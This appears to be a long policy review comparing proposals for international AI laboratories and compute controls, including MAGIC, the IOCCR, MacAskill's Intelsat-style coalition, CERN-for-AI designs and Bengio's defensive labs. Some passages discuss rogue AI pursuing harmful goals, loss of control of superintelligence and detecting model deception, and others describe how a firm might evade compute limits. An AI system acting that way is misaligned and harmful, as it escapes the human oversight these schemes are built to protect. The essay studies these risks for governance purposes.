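Under a 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR), member states would gather most of the compute used for frontier AI into a few remote, closely monitored sites. This would include the chips that run finished models as well as those that train them, so the organisation could see what people were using AI for. Research above a compute threshold could take place only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. Countries would later get some of the compute back through quotas, to run the organisation's models for approved purposes.

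The IOCCR differs most from MAGIC in how rules would be enforced. The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules, but states would also have their own ways to stop the organisation or one another. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, a state could attack a data centre with missiles, which is one reason to build the sites far from cities. These powers are meant to protect members if the organisation becomes corrupt or captured, a risk with any single holder of such power. But the same minority could threaten to switch off everyone's AI to win an unrelated dispute, and states might disagree about what justified an attack.

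### Following a forbidden training run

Suppose a company in a MAGIC member country wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, on 10,000 rented H100s. At the rate given above, the run would take about 29 days and pass the limit on the third day.

The company first asks a cloud provider for the chips. National law forbids the provider from hosting the run, so it refuses. Most attempts would probably end here if the company was honest about its plans. If it said it wanted the chips to serve customers with an existing model, the provider would need a way to tell the two kinds of work apart.

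The company might then split the run among several providers or buy its own chips. Splitting the run would make training less efficient, but no single provider would see all of it. Buying chips would leave a record in the directory. Under Miotti's treaty, the government would also have to declare where large numbers of advanced chips were, in a way that let others check the declared sites and look for secret ones. Visits by independent investigators are less certain, because states promise only to negotiate the rules for them.

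If a regulator discovers the run, MAGIC's emergency system should take over. *Taking control* describes this system as a "kill switch" with three parts: detection, an alarm and a response. Officials who spot the run would alert MAGIC and the other authorities, then order the company or its provider to stop. They would need to act quickly, because a company with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in about seven hours. Governments would hold regular drills to test the speed of the response. In one suggested drill, the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

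The company might dispute the FLOP count for its training run. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most of their training arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, which are faster to process. Read literally, the definition would leave out most of the run, though better drafting could fix this. A model that already existed when the order arrived would be harder to deal with, because the company could delete its weights but could not easily prove that it had kept no copy.

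Punishment is the least developed part of the scheme. Miotti's treaty sets no penalty for the company, so any fine or prison sentence would have to come from national law. The government must report a suspected violation to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI compute, each have a veto there. Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a fuller process, in which an adjudicator would hear the dispute and recommend penalties, and the council would decide on enforcement.

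If the government protected its company, MAGIC's other members could cut off the country's supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and perhaps impose wider sanctions. That would hurt a country that imports its chips, though it could keep using those it already had. The threat would be much weaker against the United States, which has most of the compute and designs most of the leading chips. A government could also leave the treaty by giving six months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A rival's secret project would be an obvious reason to leave.

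### How much the laboratory adds to the ban

In this example, national laws, cloud companies, inspectors and export controls stop the run, and they could do so even if MAGIC had no researchers. Even people who support the ban could therefore question the need for the laboratory, since the ban provides most of the safety. Miotti's own treaty also starts with the ban and leaves the international agency to later negotiations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals since 2023, recommends strict oversight above a compute threshold and a power to pause development, but does not recommend giving one laboratory the exclusive right to build.

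A laboratory could also make things worse. *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, by the futurist David Wood (2024), points out that even very careful people, under no pressure from competitors, could lose control of a superintelligence, and that supposedly secure sites sometimes fail. Wood would first stop everyone from building one, then possibly allow a single authorised project if the science of intelligence went well.

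Supporters of the laboratory reply that states will accept a ban only if somebody still builds advanced AI and shares the benefits with them. A poor country that gives up advanced AI altogether loses the hope of new medicines and growth, and a leading country loses its advantage as well. Membership of MAGIC would offer both countries a share of the results and give the poorer one some influence over decisions that companies now make without it. Wood agrees that guaranteed benefits would make a ban easier to accept, but thinks they could come from "passive" AI systems that fall short of superintelligence. If so, states could share the benefits by taxing the companies that build such systems, without a joint laboratory.

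Another reply is that no ban will last, because more people will be able to build dangerous AI as chips and algorithms improve. It may therefore be better for a careful group to build it first. Wood rejects this argument for starting with a laboratory. Better monitoring, including by narrow AI systems, could make a ban last longer, and people might lose interest in building superintelligence once they understood the danger. This may be too hopeful, since the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI could fall quickly. But if monitoring failed, the laboratory would also lose its monopoly and again have to choose between safety and speed.

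The strongest justification for the laboratory may be that somebody has to work out when the ban can end. Miotti's treaty would allow states to lift the limit once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build and use human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Researchers may not be able to get that evidence without experimenting on systems more powerful than the ban allows. If so, the world would need at least one place where they could do it legally. That place could begin as a small research centre with permission to run particular experiments and no mandate to build superintelligence.

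## The case for a coalition of democracies that includes the United States

A single world laboratory would need the United States and China to share control of a technology in which each hopes to lead. Some researchers think this is infeasible for now, and that pushing for it could leave the world with no joint laboratory. They would start with an alliance of democracies led by the United States and offer other countries a share of the results.

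The most detailed plan of this kind is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill. He wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might prepare for very advanced AI. It includes a draft treaty, partly because political opinion might change suddenly and governments would then need a plan at short notice. MacAskill is sure that many of the details are wrong and doesn't currently plan to continue the research.

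In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better comparison than CERN. Allies helped to pay for the aircraft and got access in tiers, with the US government first. The programme is also notorious for running late and over budget.

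### Why they would not start with every country

MacAskill favours this coalition mainly because he thinks it is more feasible than a global democracy, which would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. The United States might respond by building AGI alone.

Another reason for a coalition of democracies is the power the laboratory might gain. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and its capabilities grow extremely fast. If the explosion were large enough, whoever built AGI first might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military. If the laboratory built it first, its board would in effect govern the world. They therefore want to design the laboratory with that possibility in mind, and above all to keep it from becoming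 an autocracy.

One argument for a coalition of democracies is that it would achieve most of the gain in representation that including every country would. Going from one ruler to a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a coalition of several hundred million people to all 8 billion multiplies it by only ten or so. Proponents also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

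The coalition would leave out nine in ten people, and the counting argument does little for them. MacAskill accepts that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give anyone outside the United States a say. Also, 31% is nearly a third, and such views would matter most in the country with the most votes.

### How the coalition compares with the alternatives

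MacAskill weighs the coalition against three other ways to build AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the US government alone | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a bigger lead, which leaves time to pause | More bureaucracy, so it may fall behind or make dangerous mistakes; more people who could leak secrets |
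| Private companies under regulation | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; probably better security | Concentrates power, which someone could abuse; less innovation |
| A global project led by the UN | Easier to bring about; gives away less to authoritarian states; less exposed to vetoes in the Security Council | Less legitimate; China is more likely to stay out, so there could be a race or a conflict |

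The case against a US-only project is largely about the risk of dictatorship. MacAskill expects coalition members to demand checks and balances because each would fear the others. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a one in ten chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that most of them did would be below one in 1,000. But this reasoning depends on the leaders having similar voting power. MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes, so the American government could win any simple majority vote alone. The protection would have to come from the few decisions that need more than a simple majority.

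The choice between a coalition and regulated companies is closer. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least briefly, so that the laboratory can slow down when AI starts to improve very quickly. Even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. But MacAskill also worries about concentrated power, slow or poor decisions, and how unusual the arrangement would be.

These doubts have grown. According to a footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and puts more weight on the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because a small lead would be less likely to turn into overwhelming power and companies would have less need to stop and fix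 their systems.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, but the feasibility ranking qualifies MacAskill's claim that a coalition is unusually feasible. A coalition is more feasible than a UN project but less feasible than a private one, since companies are already building frontier AI without any treaty.

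### Intelsat, the precedent

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Hadshar, describes Intelsat's early history.

In 1961, soon after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a worldwide satellite system. The United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a system that reached developing countries would spread American influence there. The likely alternative was a monopoly owned by the telephone company AT&T that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to create the system with other countries. The president chose three of its directors.

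The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone. But it needed other countries to build ground stations or at least allow them, and imposing a system on them would have spoiled the propaganda victory. American officials kept the talks away from the UN, where they expected Soviet delays and demands for one vote per country. They negotiated with the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia instead, and signed interim agreements in August 1964. The first satellite was launched in April 1965. By 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

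Each country's share of the votes depended on its use, which the negotiators first estimated from its international telephone traffic. They also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes. Its share would fall as other countries joined, but the newcomers could hold no more than 17% in total, and the agreement guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

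It still needed allies for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required a further 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members had not agreed after 60 days, certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches, required only a further 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice members made most decisions unanimously.

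Members invested capital and paid to use the system. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

The Europeans accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position when the permanent terms were negotiated. Those terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use, took management away from COMSAT over a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier to set up regional systems. National and regional satellites, and finally fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. It had to cut prices in rich countries to compete, and its rules against price discrimination meant cutting them in poor countries too.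 The United States also had less reason to support Intelsat after the Cold War, and it became a private company in 2001.

Intelsat shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a strategic technology it could have built alone. But the bargain depended on the allies' negotiating position improving over time. If AGI widens the American lead, the allies will have less bargaining power when they renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. AGI would also have far more important military uses than Intelsat's satellites, which makes its technical secrets harder to share. According to a reply in the online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a version for AGI might share only some kinds of information.

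The allies have a stronger bargaining position in one respect than they did in 1964. The United States did not need their technology for satellites, but it now relies on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC to make the most advanced chips. This could get the allies better terms, but it could also slow the talks, since the 1964 agreements came quickly partly because Europe had so little to bargain with.

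### How an "Intelsat for AGI" would work

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the chip supply. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. It could join later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

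The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy a further 23% in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. The last 10% would go to countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would get profits but no votes. MacAskill and Hadshar want voting shares to be fixed, because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

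Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the values it follows, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving allies real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs everything else without much bureaucracy.

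The United States could still reach a two-thirds majority without any ally. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and only equity with voting rights counted, it would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. The main check would then be the founders' separate consent, which MacAskill's summary of the plan includes but the draft treaty omits.

The organisation would contract out AI development to one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt, and would own the resulting models. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with shared kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover. MacAskill admits that this spending would speed up AI development, but would accept AGI sooner in exchange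 for a lead big enough to allow pauses. This is a gamble, because the speed-up would be immediate and the members might later decide not to pause.

Members would pool money, chips and research. MacAskill's texts differ on how much AI development would stay private. The plan's summary bans all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty lets others train models above 10^27 FLOP if they get permission and accept checks that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is 1,000 times MAGIC's, and a company with 100,000 H100 chips would need more than nine months to reach it.

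In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill goes further in the same direction, suggesting that the project should have a monopoly only on large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens. Companies could continue to sell other advanced AI, and governments could subsidise especially helpful kinds, such as tools for forecasting or negotiating treaties. Industry would have less reason to object, and countries outside the project would have less reason to build their own AI.

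Drawing the line is hard, as it is for the rule in *A Narrow Path* on AIs that improve other AIs, because a model that is good at programming will help with AI research whatever its developer intended. MacAskill replies that the law also bans financial fraud without specifying every case, and that inspectors would have only a handful of companies to watch.

Countries that stayed outside would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train models above the threshold without permission. They would get a fraction of the profits, paid access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products, and promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Outside countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

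### Why governments might agree

Allies have a strong reason to want such a coalition. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes how states that cannot build frontier AI must either rely on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of them and become weaker. If they rely on these systems, their supplier can withhold its best models or steal their data. Membership would give allies some say over their supplier, though they would still depend on it.

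The United States' reasons to agree are less clear. MacAskill points to allied money and talent, and to a more secure supply of chips. Allies could also threaten, for example, to withhold chipmaking machines or to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker founded partly to prevent an American monopoly. Belfield thinks the threat of an allied project without the United States would be credible enough to give allies some leverage, but doubts that East Asian countries could risk losing American military protection. Europe's new EFAI laboratory is currently far too small to pose such a threat. It starts with just over €1 billion, about a hundredth of what the European Commission was reportedly considering for AI research when Belfield wrote.

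MacAskill thinks American leaders would give up much more if they expected an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet. In that case, the main attraction of joining would be sharing the cost. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AI companies have so far raised enough money from private investors. The American case for joining is therefore weakest in the situation MacAskill considers more likely.

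### Brundage's CERN for AI

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, wants to merge the leading AI efforts gradually. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he defines a CERN for AI as a civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies pool their resources to make AI secure, safe and good for the whole world. The project would become the leading developer over time.

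Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, and acknowledges that the definition leaves much open. Supporters of a CERN for AI could disagree about its basic goals, which countries would join, and what those countries and the companies would get in return. They could also disagree about whether it should be a government agency or a non-profit, whether it should start from scratch or build on existing companies, and whether it should absorb other developers or work beside them. Other open questions on which they could differ are who would make decisions, what order to do things in and how to sell the results.

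Brundage's own version sets out the order of steps most clearly. Members would first develop chips and data centres secure enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing model weights. Next they would pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. Only then would they combine their compute and methods to build AI well beyond human ability. Finally they would distribute the benefits, sometimes through weaker versions of the models. Brundage puts security first because reckless groups could otherwise steal whatever the members achieved together. But companies would keep improving their models during the early steps, so the security work would have to move quickly.

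Brundage's project could start without a grand treaty. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go up to 3%. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. No one would have to take a big risk at any one time, which makes the project easier to begin than MacAskill's plan. It is also less definite about how power would be shared. Brundage wants to pool AI capabilities while spreading control over them, and suggests that randomly chosen people might make some decisions, but does not specify voting shares. The proposal also leaves military uses and commercial rights unresolved.

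The United States would ideally lead from the start, with early help from the other Five Eyes countries, the main chip suppliers and the EU. Brundage hopes every country will eventually take part, and thinks members cannot put off the question of China for long.

### Leaving China out

The main objection to an alliance of democracies is that it may make the race with China worse. China would face a single bloc with most of the world's AI chips and a plan to build superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. Bostrom also points out that an Intelsat for AGI would not by itself stop anyone from starting a rival project. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with Intersputnik, which stayed small.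 But the Soviet Union was behind in the technology, and it had little need for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China has strong AI companies and far more at stake.

Supporters of the alliance reply that a bloc that was years ahead would have time to stop and fix a safety problem. Two blocs could therefore be safer than many competing developers, provided the gap between them was large enough. The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind, so pooling American and allied resources would have to widen the gap considerably to create such a lead.

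MacAskill would also give China reasons not to race. It could join as a non-founding member, buy equity and vote. Rejecting a willing applicant would count as a major decision, so under the full voting rule the United States could not do it alone. If China stayed outside but in good standing, its share of the reserved equity would be a little under 1%, which might be worth a great deal if AGI made the world vastly richer. But China would first have to give up its own frontier training, then trust the coalition to keep its promises, even though it might soon be too powerful for anyone to enforce them.

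Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but thinks China would find an alliance less frightening than a purely American project. An American president could not easily persuade allied governments and companies to join a surprise attack without word getting out. Members would also have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this information with China, and perhaps allow inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties. These measures could ease China's fear of a sudden attack, but would do less about its fear of falling steadily behind, which accurate information about the alliance's progress might even confirm.

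## The case for a shared laboratory that works beside the companies

An exclusive world laboratory and an American-led coalition would both need powerful governments or companies to give something up. Some researchers propose a much less demanding plan, in which states would pool money, chips and scientists in a shared laboratory while companies carried on building frontier AI. The laboratory would do safety research that companies neglect, or provide models for people the market serves badly. A few willing countries could start one without waiting for the United States or China.

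*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, an "AI Safety Project" for research and a "Frontier AI Collaborative" for access to advanced AI. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with Dafoe, Brundage and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. The paper treats both bodies as options to investigate and gives nearly as much space to the obstacles as to the benefits.

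### Safety research

The AI Safety Project would resemble CERN and the fusion project ITER. It would have a lot of compute, its own engineers and access to companies' models, and it would recruit leading experts to work out how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. Unlike CERN, it would not have to be an intergovernmental organisation, because so much of the expertise is in companies and non-profits. Countries disagreed in 2023 about how dangerous AI was, so Ho and colleagues expected a few worried governments and companies to start the project and others to join later. It would publish its safety findings. Members could own commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give more countries a reason to join.

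One obstacle is that the project would compete with the companies for the same few safety researchers. A researcher who leaves a company to join the project no longer sees how that company trains its models, and the company loses someone who might have objected to a risky release. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both.

Getting access to the models may be harder. An outsider who can study a model closely may also be able to copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to refuse, and a leak could spread dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues point out that the access researchers need depends on their work. They can develop tests for dangerous abilities just by sending a model questions. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model,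 needs the weights, but an older and less sensitive model may be enough.

Elliot Jones took up the same idea in a chapter of *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024), published by Chatham House, a London policy institute. Jones thinks an international laboratory might be able to obtain models from several companies and compare their safety, bias and robustness, which no single company could do. It could also produce benchmarks and auditing tools that companies have little reason to pay for, and involve scientists from countries with little compute of their own. It might be quicker to build than a physics laboratory, because a data centre can grow by adding more chips, whereas more than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent over a decade on the Large Hadron Collider.

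But a laboratory that concentrated on safety would probably not have the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies for information about them. Companies want to keep their data and designs private, and they publish other information only after a delay. Good researchers may not want to work behind the companies. Jones contrasts this with aerospace, where firms have to share safety information. A similar law for AI would help the laboratory a great deal, because a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it when a study becomes embarrassing.

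Jones also doubts that laboratory research can cover all the risks. Some appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose, and some disputes about safety are disagreements about values. In such cases, technical fixes could distract governments from regulation. Jones concludes that a CERN for AI is a credible option but might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

### Models for people the market neglects

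The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership between governments and companies. It would buy access to advanced AI, or pay for new systems, and distribute them to people who would otherwise go without. Ho and colleagues argue that companies may not do this on their own. Their models may work badly in some languages or reflect values that don't suit some societies, their prices may be too high, and they may restrict access to stop others from imitating their products.

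One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance. It negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries and uses advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a vaccine if somebody develops it. The Collaborative could likewise promise to buy, say, a tutoring system in a language with few paying customers. Other precedents concern dangerous technology. The IAEA keeps a bank of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails, and the Baruch Plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority.

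Ho and colleagues are unsure that the Collaborative would be a good way to help poor countries. Besides access to AI, people need reliable infrastructure, training and local businesses that can use the technology. If the Collaborative paid for all that, the money might do more good in an ordinary development programme. Spreading powerful models also conflicts with keeping them away from people who would misuse them. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative may have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that accept common rules, in which case some of the people it was set up to help would not benefit.

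By 2026 scientists in rich countries were complaining about access too. In September, Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the Université de Montréal, proposed a public alternative in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The solution came from an internal model that OpenAI described as significantly more capable than anything it sold, and mathematicians were arguing about how the company had obtained and released the result. Koukoulopoulos also mentions Julia Stadlmann, who spent two years on the first improvement in over a decade to the record for bounded gaps between prime numbers, only for AI-assisted efforts to beat her result within days.

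Koukoulopoulos has four objections to leaving frontier AI to a handful of companies:

- Research data can be confidential, and scientists need to know who is accountable if it leaks.
- Scientists put unfinished ideas into these systems, and fear that a later system might reproduce or build on them.
- Companies gain from fast, spectacular results, while science also needs checking, proper credit and people who understand the proof.
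- The strongest models go only to researchers whom the companies employ or choose to work with.

The remedy would be publicly funded frontier AI for academic research. Everyone would get free basic access, and teams with bigger projects would apply for more compute. Koukoulopoulos suggests that Canada and the EU build it together, since both are already spending heavily. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI compute. The day before the post appeared, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member.

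To meet the first two objections, a public system would need clear rules on data and would have to be good enough that scientists chose to use it, but it would not have to be the best in the world. The fourth objection is much harder to meet, because the public system would have to match models that companies have not released. Koukoulopoulos accepts that public AI cannot stop companies from pursuing scientific results, so it would not have protected Stadlmann's record.

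### Bengio's network of defensive laboratories

Two months after the paper with Ho, Bengio (2023) published a more ambitious proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He worries that regulation will not stop everyone, and that a criminal group, a careless company or an army may eventually create a "rogue AI", one that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended it to. People may then need AI at least as capable to defend themselves. Bengio wants a group of democracies to fund several non-profit laboratories whose only mission is to develop such defences safely.

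He gives several reasons for wanting more than one laboratory. If one country's democracy collapsed, the others would have comparable AI and could keep that country in check. If one laboratory lost control of a system, that system would face several others of equal ability. Research also tends to go faster when groups try different approaches and share what they learn, as happened in the early years of deep learning, the method behind today's models.

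The laboratories would share their work with one another but keep much of it from the public, because an attacker who knew the defences could plan around them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool compute. It would also work with a global body such as the UN to share some of the safety methods with countries outside the network. Useful by-products, for instance in medicine, would go to universities and companies to develop.

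Bengio opposes letting companies run the laboratories because investors would push for market share over safety. An AI that cannot act on its own, for example, is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Governments have a different conflict of interest, since they may want military or economic dominance. He therefore proposes that several governments negotiate the funding together and agree not to use the AI for dominance, while the laboratories stay legally independent. It is uncertain how well this would work, because a government that pays for the world's most powerful defensive AI will be tempted to use it for other things, especially in a war.

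The bigger weakness is the assumption that the network would be ahead of any rogue AI. Bengio expected rogue AIs to draw on the latest published research, so a network could keep its lead by keeping its own advances secret. But by late 2026 the strongest models come from companies that also keep their methods secret. If a rogue system came out of one of those companies, a network a year behind would have little to stop it with. Sharing advances among many laboratories also means that a thief needs to break into only the least secure one.

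Bengio has continued to argue for international management. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) calls for treating transformative AI as a global public good, on the grounds that concentrated power, rogue AI and destructive acts by weaker groups all threaten the whole world.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

Europe has gone furthest towards a shared laboratory, although what exists so far is modest. Von der Leyen promised a CERN for AI in July 2024, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed design early the next year, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy and then scale up the best approaches into cutting-edge systems. It would also develop applications for social problems and better hardware. This goes well beyond the AI Safety Project,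 because the laboratory would build models that compete with the companies' own.

The research would run on two tracks. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund universities and companies, as at ARPA, the American defence research agency whose model several countries have copied. In-house teams would do work that needs tight security or daily collaboration. Member countries would keep ultimate control. One expert board would check that the work fitted the mission, and another would advise on scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology.

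Petropoulos and colleagues recommend setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body the EU can create under its existing treaties. This would avoid negotiating a new treaty, but unlike CERN, the laboratory would be an EU institution with outside partners. They thought Europe could still catch up because the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently done well with relatively few resources. Nearly two years later, Europe is still behind, though nobody has tried their plan with anything close to the €30–35 billion they wanted for the first three years.

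In November 2025 the Commission instead launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) describes RAISE as the Commission's way of delivering von der Leyen's promise. Its core was €107 million in research grants for work such as laboratory automation, doctoral training and AI models for materials science. RAISE links existing institutes and has no new physical institute of its own. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual review of AI, said after three sessions on RAISE that he still had no idea what it was "in concrete terms". Others at the launch liked the vision but wanted more money, and some feared that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

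RAISE was still in its pilot phase in August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). In October the Commission opened it to donations from industry and foundations, as The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports. Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the first to pledge support, and contributions can include models and computing time. CERN announced a partnership with Mistral to develop what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics. Scientists will probably benefit, but a public body that relies on companies for models and compute gives Europe little independence from them.

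Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of "playing with words". In an article for Science|Business, they name six features that made CERN successful and argue that the Commission has created nothing like it. Their criticism also covers the AI gigafactories, large clusters of chips for which the EU opened a call in July 2026. The think tank's design does better against their list, but would not satisfy it completely:

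| Feature of CERN | RAISE | Design by Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States set it up by treaty | No, it is a Commission programme | No, it would be an EU Joint Undertaking |
| Independent, with public money only | No, companies contribute | Member states in control, but with some company money |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | No, it has an academic advisory board | A board of member representatives and two expert boards |
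| Large, stable, long-term funding | Small grants in a pilot phase | Large at first, with long-term funding still to agree |
| People and equipment in one place | No, it is a virtual institute | In-house teams, plus projects elsewhere |
| Scientists visit, then take their knowledge home | Training and research networks, but no central laboratory | Joint work with universities and industry |

Of these features, the concentration of talent and compute in one place probably matters most for AI. *RAISE the bar*, a submission to the Commission by the Centre for Future Generations, argues that frontier research benefits from having the two together, and that Europe's are scattered. A treaty and a physical centre would help with long-term funding and security. It is less clear that a laboratory should refuse company money if doing so would leave it with too few chips.

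Europe's new EFAI project answers part of this criticism because it will be a laboratory, though private money will partly fund it. According to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news summary, it will do open research on new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, with 100 million hours of chip time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running non-stop. If they were H100s, they could perform roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations in a year, about a seventh of the threshold for a single training run in MacAskill's draft treaty. A laboratory of that size could not outdo the companies by using their methods at a larger scale, so it makes sense for it to look for a different approach.

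### If the companies stay ahead

A shared laboratory's safety research could be valuable even if the laboratory never catches up with the leading companies. A way to detect deception that works on last year's model may also work on this year's, and the laboratory could publish results that a company would keep to itself. Access to models is less of a problem than it was in 2023, since researchers can study the best open-weight models without asking anyone. But they would still miss any danger that first appears in the strongest systems. For instance, while Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, a shared laboratory could have studied it only with the company's permission.

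For the laboratory to make AI safer, companies would also have to use its findings. They may not adopt a safety method that makes their models less capable unless a rule requires every company to do so. The laboratory would make such a rule easier to write, because officials would have their own experts to consult, but it could not replace the rule. The anonymous essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that governments should put their effort into an inspectorate instead.

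Models for neglected languages or confidential research also do not need to be the most advanced in the world, although people may stop using them if a company's general model becomes much better at the same job. Bengio's defensive network, by contrast, fails if it falls far behind. A neutral coalition with strong AI might make states less afraid of losing the race, an idea Ho and colleagues call speculative, but only if it does not fall far behind either. The companies would keep racing one another, and publicly funded research might speed them up.

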